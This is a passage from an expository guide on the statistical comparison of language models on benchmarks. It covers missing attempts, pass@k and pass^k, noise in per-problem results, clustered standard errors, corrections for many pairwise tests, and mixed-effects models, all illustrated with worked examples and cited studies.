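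Some benchmarks deliberately give different tasks different numbers of attempts. *Flow-Support-Weighted Proposals for Test-Time Verified VLA Policies* (2026), a paper on controlling robots, uses a benchmark whose official settings do this. It notes that the pooled rate and the average over tasks then estimate different quantities, so a report has to specify which one it gives.

More often the counts differ because some attempts are missing. Attempts at hard problems take longer and time out more often, so an analyst who drops timed-out attempts mostly drops failures on hard problems. If a model passes nine of ten attempts at an easy problem and one of ten at a hard one, its pooled pass rate is 50%. If six of the nine hard failures were timeouts and the analyst drops them, the pooled rate rises to 10 out of 14, or 71%.

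Averaging per problem reduces this error but does not remove it. The hard problem's success rate is now one in four instead of one in ten, so the average is 57.5%. If the time limit is part of the benchmark, a timeout is a failure and should stay in the count.

When an attempt fails for a reason outside the model, such as a server crash, it is best to repeat it. Xu and Wu repeated attempts after errors in the connection to the model, but counted refusals, cut-off answers and unreadable formats as failures. Sheng and Lu excluded answers that reached the length limit. This avoids counting an unfinished answer as wrong, but it also removes problems on which the new version fails because it writes too much.

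How unscored runs are counted can noticeably change the pass rate in a small study. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports one result from 74 runs, eight of which received no score because the software around the model failed. Eight of the other 66 passed, or 12.1%. Counting the unscored runs as failures would give 10.8%, and counting them as passes would give 21.6%.

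Missing results also affect public rankings. Stanford AIMS Lab ranks the entries on its Multi-SWE-bench page by average score, although most pairs of entry and problem have no result. In the sample problems on the page, entries that use the agent OpenHands appear only on Python projects, and entries that use its multilingual version, MopenHands, appear only on projects in other languages. An OpenHands entry leads the ranking with 57%, but it is impossible to tell from the averages how much of its lead over the MopenHands entries comes from having different problems.

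### Retries and reliability

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of a model's k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the problems. Pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, averaged the same way. For k = 1, both equal the pass rate.

If a model passed c of its K attempts at a problem, we can estimate both by imagining that we pick k of those K attempts at random:

pass@k = 1 − C(K − c, k) / C(K, k)

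pass^k = C(c, k) / C(K, k)

In the example table, A passed problem 8 once in ten attempts. Five attempts drawn at random from the ten include that success half the time, so A's pass@5 on this problem is 0.5 and its pass^5 is zero.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated both measures from their ten runs on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows two of their agents and the two models of the example table:

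| Model | One attempt | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example table, A | 47% | 77% | 25% |
| Example table, B | 65% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

B's 18-point lead over A shrinks to 8 points if each model gets five tries, because A eventually solves many of the problems that B solves on the first try.

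The gaps between the columns show how a model's successes are distributed. If DeepSWE-preview had the same 34.4% chance on every problem, its pass@5 would be 88% and its pass^5 only 0.5%. If it always solved the same 34.4% of the problems, all three figures would be 34.4%. Its actual figures lie between these extremes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an average pass rate does not reveal how success probabilities vary across tasks.

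The divide between tasks is sharper in the more recent *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which gave each model four attempts at 69 programming tasks where every step builds on the model's own earlier code. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 18.5% of its attempts and solved 31.9% of the tasks at least once. That works out to 51 passes on 22 tasks, so the overall rate averages a 58% pass rate on those 22 tasks with 0% on the other 47.

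Pass@k is the right measure only if something can pick out the successful attempt, such as a proof checker or a thorough set of tests. Pass^k suits work that nobody reviews. A Princeton University study of 14 models released between early 2024 and late 2025 reports that accuracy rose steadily while reliability, which includes consistency between runs, improved only slightly. The study used a limited set of benchmarks.

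The choice of measure can change which model is better. Wang describes a model A that has a 10% chance of solving every problem, and a model B that always solves half of them and never solves the rest. B's pass rate is five times as high. But with a reliable checker and enough retries, A solves everything while B stays at 50%. A overtakes B at the seventh attempt, with a pass@7 of 52%. Wang notes that the later stages of training can cause this kind of trade-off, raising a model's average while making its answers less varied.

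In the VeriContest proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro similarly trailed GPT-5.5 by four points after one attempt but led by one point after ten.

Voting can also erase a gap without a checker. In another of Wang's examples, A has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and B has a 90% chance. If each model answers many times and submits its most common answer, both pass rates approach 100%. A 30-point improvement in the pass rate may matter little to a team that already uses voting. Voting requires a way to recognize when two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for programs.

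### Reading too much into single problems

Per-problem results can lead readers to make the opposite mistake and treat every difference as real. Suppose two identical models each make five attempts at 100 problems, with a 50% chance of passing on each attempt. Their observed success rates will differ by 40 percentage points or more on about 34 of the problems, and by 60 points or more on about 11.

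The same noise inflates estimates of how much two models really differ from problem to problem. To plan the sample size, we subtracted this noise from the variance of the example table's paired differences. Wang calls this step the small-K correction:

true variance of the differences ≈ observed variance − average of [s_A(1 − s_A) + s_B(1 − s_B)] / (K − 1)

In the example table, prediction noise makes up about 60% of the apparent variation between problems. Adding problems doesn't remove this excess, because it is the same on average for every problem. In Wang's test on the MATH500 problems, with five attempts each, the uncorrected estimate was typically off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled problems.

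Teams often make the mistake worse by testing a new version on the problems that the current model failed. If the example table's success rates are the true ones and the current model, A, tries each problem once, the new version, B, will pass about 42% of the problems that A failed, which looks like a jump from 0% to 42%. But A would pass about 21% of them on a second try, so about half of the apparent gain comes from choosing problems on which A had been unlucky. Teams can correct for this by giving A fresh attempts at the same problems or by comparing both versions on the whole benchmark.

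Reading transcripts has the same weakness. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* focuses on tasks that the base model failed and the trained model passed to find out what training changed. It describes recurring failures that the trained model avoided, such as breaking one feature while adding another. Some of the base model's failures were probably bad luck, and running it a second time on each task would have shown how many.

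Cacioli's data show the pattern for a whole update, from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Among the questions that Llama 3 passed in at most two of ten attempts, 163 reliably improved and none got worse. Among those it passed at least eight times, 105 got worse and none improved. He attributes much of this to regression toward the middle, since scores near 0% or 100% can hardly become more extreme. Llama 3.1 also got worse in physics and better in law, while Qwen3 did the opposite. Regression toward the middle alone would not make the two model families differ in this way.

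A claim that the pass rate on one problem rose or fell needs its own test, and ten attempts are rarely enough. The largest gap in the example table is on problem 6, which A passed three times and B eight. Fisher's exact test, which compares the two counts, gives p = 0.07. Testing hundreds of problems this way also requires a correction for the number of tests, since 900 tests at the 0.05 level could produce up to 45 false positives on average.

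### What to publish

The most useful thing a team can publish is a table of passes and attempts for each model on each problem. Readers can then run a paired test, calculate pass@k for any k and find the problems that an update broke. The NIST draft that Princeton University commented on already suggests reporting results for individual items, and Princeton also asks for the variation between runs on each task. The table should also list the attempts that the team excluded and why.

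The text of a comparison can give wins and losses next to the difference in pass rates. In the example table, B leads by 18 points, with seven wins, one loss and two ties. Cacioli recommends reporting the share of problems that changed in either direction, which he calls churn. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) proposes a related figure for compressed models, based on whether they still answer the same questions correctly.

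A plot of the paired differences shows the rest. For the example table, it would have these bars:

| B's passes minus A's, out of ten | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Most of the bars lie to the right of zero, so B's lead comes from moderate gains on many problems rather than one large gain. To show how much of the spread is noise, a team can randomly split one model's attempts into two halves and plot the differences between them in the same way. Each half has only half as many attempts, so the noise in this second plot will be about 1.4 times as wide as in the first.

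Publishing the models' full answers lets other people apply a different scoring rule. Xu and Wu released every response, so a reader who cares only about IFBench's loose scoring can rescore the three models without paying for new attempts.

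## What changes when problems are related or many models are compared?

The paired t-test and McNemar's test treat problems as independent and compare two models at a time. Many benchmarks contain related problems, such as several questions about one passage, one question translated into many languages, or many issues from one code repository. A leaderboard of 100 models has 4,950 possible pairs to compare.

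### Questions that share a passage

If a benchmark has 16 questions about one passage and model A misreads the passage, A may fail all 16. Those failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to 16. Statisticians call such a group of related problems a cluster. The design effect from repeated attempts applies here too, and equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ for m problems per cluster, where ρ is now the correlation between scores in the same cluster.

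Miller measured the effect for Anthropic models on DROP and RACE-H, which test reading comprehension, and on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics questions in ten languages each:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Standard error, ignoring clusters | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 points | 1.34 points | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 points | 1.62 points | 1.88 |
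| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 points | 0.51 points | 1.10 |

DROP's 9,622 questions therefore measured a model about as precisely as 1,000 unrelated questions would.

These ratios apply to one model's score. In a paired comparison, a hard passage usually lowers both models' scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared effect. Clustering still matters if the gap between the models varies across passages, for example because B is better at passages full of dates. The ratio for a paired difference is therefore often smaller, but an analyst has to measure it.

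### The clustered standard error of a paired difference

Take each problem's paired difference and subtract the average difference, which gives the problem's deviation. Miller's formula is then equivalent to:

clustered standard error = √[sum over clusters of (total deviation in the cluster)²] / n

The deviations in a cluster are summed before squaring, so the standard error grows if they tend to have the same sign. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the standard error is close to the ordinary paired standard error.

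Suppose the ten problems in the example table came from five repositories, with problems 1 and 2 from the first, 3 and 4 from the second, and so on. The deviations, in passes out of ten, add up to −3.6, 0.4, 5.4, 1.4 and −3.6 for the five repositories. The squares of these totals sum to 57.2, so the standard error is √57.2 / 10 = 0.76 passes, or 7.6 percentage points, compared with 6.1 points for the ordinary paired standard error.

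Accounting for clustering can change whether a difference is statistically significant. In one of Miller's invented comparisons, two models differ by 2.7 points on MGSM, and the clustered paired standard error is 1.7 points (p ≈ 0.11). If the standard error treated the translations of each problem as independent, the same gap would have a p-value below 0.01.

Clustering matters for groups that another version of the benchmark would replace, such as passages. If every version would have the same subjects in the same proportions, the differences between subjects are not sampling noise. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* grouped the MATH-500 problems by subject and difficulty level and found a correlation of 0.40 within groups. But when every simulated benchmark had the same mix of subjects and levels, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time.

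### Too few clusters

The clustered standard error above gives B's lead a z-score of 2.4 and a p-value of 0.017. This p-value is too low because five clusters provide only five independent totals, too few to estimate the spread reliably. The usual correction multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, and uses the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. The standard error becomes 8.5 points, t is 2.13 and p is 0.10. Because the clusters are of equal size, a paired t-test on the five cluster averages gives the same result.

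Even this correction can be too lenient. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn that no minimum number of clusters is safe. The t-test can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters of similar size and unreliable with 200 very unequal ones. In an extreme simulation they describe, with 201 clusters and half of the sample in one of them, tests at the 0.05 level gave false positives almost half the time. A dominant cluster pulls the overall average towards its own, so its deviations from the overall average look smaller than they should.

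This warning applies to SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 problems come from only 12 repositories, with 231 of the problems from Django. Claims about other repositories are therefore based on few clusters, one of which contains nearly half the problems.

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap as a routine check. It generates artificial data in which the null hypothesis is true, typically by flipping the signs of all the deviations in a cluster together. For paired comparisons, a simpler, related method is the sign-flip permutation test applied to whole clusters. In the five-repository example, the clusters' total differences are 0, 4, 9, 5 and 0 passes. Only three are non-zero, so there are eight possible sign patterns and the p-value cannot be lower than 2/8, or 0.25.

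Another common method is to bootstrap whole clusters. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark about gaps in descriptions of research ideas, compares GPT-5.6 Sol with Claude Sonnet 5 by resampling whole repositories, papers and projects. This method also fails with few clusters, since there is little to resample. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* tested it on GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of school mathematics problems from templates, and on SWE-bench. The 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time with 100 GSM-Symbolic problems from ten templates, and only 53% of the time with 40 SWE-bench problems from two repositories.

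Another option is to estimate the correlation within clusters from earlier results and widen the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on both benchmarks. The correlation was about 0.74 within templates and 0.04 within repositories. Even a low correlation matters when clusters are large. For example, 40 problems from two repositories gave only about as much information as 26 randomly chosen ones. Much of the repository effect came from differences in difficulty, which pairing would largely remove.

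### False positives from many pairwise tests

Four models make six pairs. If all four models are equal and the six tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equal models 2,000 times with 400 shared problems and got at least one false positive in 19% of the simulations. The rate is below 26% because the tests share models, so when one model scores high by chance, all three of its comparisons shift together.

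The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. The chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the individual tests' chances, so it stays at or below 5% however the tests are correlated. In the simulation, this chance was 4.2%.

Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee and is never less sensitive:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
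2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one less, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That result and all the later ones are not significant.

Papers usually report Holm-adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. The method adjusts p-values from smallest to largest and never lets an adjusted value fall below the previous one, so several can be identical. *evalci* compared nine models on MMLU, and three gaps between neighbors in the ranking had the same adjusted p-value, 0.065. The paper highlights only the eight neighboring pairs but corrects for all 36, which is right because a ranking implies all the comparisons. Testing 36 pairs and correcting for only eight would produce too many false positives.

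Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces power. Kotawala calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies the number of problems needed by 2.11. Of the ten pairs that differed by 2 to 5 points, four had too few problems before the correction and six after it. Benjamini and Hochberg's method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, rather than the chance of having any. It suits a team that screens many variants and will retest the promising ones.

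Choosing the comparisons in advance also preserves statistical power. If the question is which of nine variants beat the current model, only nine of the 45 possible pairwise comparisons matter. Dunnett's test is designed for this. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used it to compare several models with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on yes/no questions about 200 papers.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated eleven ways of handling multiple tests and recommends two that are less familiar:

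- Shaffer's procedure, for fewer than 30 problems, refines Holm's by using logical links between the hypotheses. If A equals B and B equals C, for example, A must equal C.
- The Romano-Wolf procedure, for 30 problems or more, resamples all the models' scores together and so takes account of the correlation between tests. It can give too many false positives if a model passes or fails almost everything.

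Holm is a reasonable default because the other two procedures improved on it only slightly. On simulated pass/fail data, the power to detect the best model was 22.8% with either of them and 21.9% with Holm.

None of these corrections removes the luck in the winner's score. Xu and colleagues repeatedly redrew the SWE-bench Verified problems and ranked all 173 entries each time. Each of the two tied leaders came first in only about 30% of the redraws, and 13 entries had overlapping ranges of plausible ranks at the top. The redraws contained 268 problems instead of 500, which makes the ranking look somewhat less stable than it is. To check their own correction for the winner's score, they chose the leader on half of a benchmark's problems and rescored it on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.38 points to 0.73 across 14 benchmarks.

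### An overall test first

Many researchers first test whether any of the models differ, and compare pairs of models only if that test is significant. Janez Demšar recommended this two-stage approach in 2006 for comparing classifiers across many data sets.

The usual overall test for average scores is repeated-measures ANOVA (analysis of variance). With J models and n problems, it computes:

F = [variation between model averages / (J − 1)] / [leftover variation / ((n − 1)(J − 1))]

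Both variations are sums of squares. The leftover variation is what remains after subtracting each model's average and each problem's average, so differences in problem difficulty don't count as noise.

For two models, repeated-measures ANOVA is equivalent to the paired t-test. In the example table, the variation between models is 16.2 and the leftover variation is 16.8 on nine degrees of freedom, so F = 16.2 / (16.8 / 9) = 8.68. This is the square of the paired t-value of 2.95, and the p-value is again 0.016. An ordinary ANOVA that ignores which problem each score came from gives F = 1.07, the square of the unpaired t-value.

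Friedman's test ranks the models on each problem and tests whether their average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. With pass/fail scores, all the models that pass a problem tie. For two models with one attempt per problem, the tie-corrected statistic equals the square of McNemar's z.

The usual follow-up to Friedman's test, the Nemenyi test, is a poor choice for pass/fail scores. In Arawjo's simulations, it gave almost no false positives but had a power of only 7.8%, about a third of Holm's. Its formula assumes that ties are rare, so with pass/fail scores it overestimates how much the ranks vary by chance.

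Pairwise tests need correction even when the overall test is significant. If nine models are equal and a tenth is much worse, the overall test will almost always be significant because of the tenth model, and the 36 uncorrected tests among the other nine will often produce a false positive. Bonferroni and Holm control the error rate without an overall test, so a team that only cares about particular pairs can skip that test.

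### Six models on 1,497 questions

Mandujano Reyes applied these methods to six open models with similar pass rates, from 23.8% to 29.1%, on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions drawn in proportion from 14 subjects. Of the 15 pairs, these five were significant before correction:

| Pair (better model first) | Gap | Paired p-value | Significant after Holm or Bonferroni? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 / Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 5.3 points | below 0.001 | Yes |
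| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 / Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 4.0 points | 0.001 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 / Yi-6B | 3.8 points | 0.003 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 / Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 3.7 points | 0.009 | No |
| Yi-6B-Chat / Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 | 3.3 points | 0.010 | No |

Holm's procedure stops at the fourth pair because its p-value of 0.009 is above that step's threshold of 0.05/12, or about 0.004. No model differed significantly from the one ranked directly below it.

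Pairing scores by question strengthened the overall test but did not change the number of significant pairs. The repeated-measures ANOVA gave F = 4.45 (p = 0.0005), while the version that ignores which question each score came from gave F = 2.90 (p = 0.013). Friedman's test also gave p = 0.0005.

The published data cover all 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, and using them all would have made the standard errors about a third as large. The borderline results therefore illustrate how corrections work but are not the best available evidence about these six models.

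### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects model handles pairing, clusters and many models in one calculation. It describes each score as a sum:

score = model's average + cluster effect + problem effect + noise

The analyst estimates each model's average separately, as a fixed effect. The cluster and problem effects are random effects, which the method treats as draws from a bell curve and summarizes by their variance. The same formulas handle missing results and clusters of unequal size.

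With random effects for question and subject, Mandujano Reyes got the same F of 4.45 as the repeated-measures ANOVA. An earlier attempt included only the subject effect, so differences in difficulty between questions counted as noise. F was then only 3.07, and the standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 points, close to the unpaired value, instead of 1.30. Leaving out the question effect loses most of the benefit of pairing.

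Two defensible methods gave different results for Mistral-7B v0.1 against Yi-6B. The difference was significant in the paired test at the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033, but not in the full mixed model, which gave p = 0.0034. The mixed model used the same standard error, 1.30 points, for all 15 pairs, while the separate paired tests had standard errors between 1.13 and 1.40. With this many questions, the paired test is the better guide to a single pair because it doesn't assume that all pairs are equally noisy. The choice of correction also affects the conclusion, since the mixed-model result is significant at the 0.05 level under Tukey's correction, which is designed for comparing all pairs (adjusted p = 0.040), but not under Bonferroni's.

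The subject effect in this mixed model raises or lowers every language model's score equally, so it cancels when we subtract one language model's score from another's. This is why F was the same with and without it, and why it can't replace a clustered standard error. To let the gap between language models vary from cluster to cluster, the mixed model needs a separate random effect for each combination of language model and cluster.

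When language models attempt each problem repeatedly, a mixed model needs a similar term for each combination of language model and problem. *TRIAGE* (2024), a test of medical ethics in which each model answered every question nine times, includes one. Without this term, the mixed model assumes that B's advantage is the same on every problem. On the 200 attempts in the example table, the standard error would then be 4.8 points and the p-value below 0.001, as in the test for these ten problems alone. With the term, the standard error is 6.1 points and the p-value is 0.016, as in the paired t-test.

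### The logistic form and NIST's use of it

A sum of effects can predict a pass rate below 0% or above 100%. The logistic form avoids this by adding the effects on the scale of log-odds, where p is the probability of a pass:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = model effect + cluster effect + problem effect

Raising the log-odds by 1 takes a 50% pass rate to 73%, but a 90% pass rate only to 96%. To express a model's effect as a difference in pass rates, the analyst therefore has to convert it from log-odds by averaging over the problems.

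In AI 800-3, NIST recommends considering a generalized linear mixed model. Keller and colleagues applied one to language models' results on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. The mixed model's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower confidence intervals.

The model also estimates each question's difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were the hardest, and the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to difficulty for the language models. Two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, solving word problems about tables and judging logical arguments, both had average scores of about 83%. Scores varied more between questions on the table task, but results on the same question were more consistent.

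The narrower intervals depend on stronger assumptions. NIST says the method works when the statistical model is "well specified" and that analysts can check some of the assumptions against the data. Arawjo notes that the NIST analysis covers only pass/fail data, and that NIST warns that very small benchmarks limit any method of this general type.

Small or sparse data also make the variances hard to estimate. In one of Mandujano Reyes's simulations, the software estimated the variance between clusters as zero even though the data were clustered. Hardy and colleagues fitted a logistic mixed model to agent results with many missing combinations, and used Bayesian priors to keep such estimates stable. An analyst who gets a cluster variance of zero should compare the result with the clustered standard error before concluding that the problems are unrelated.
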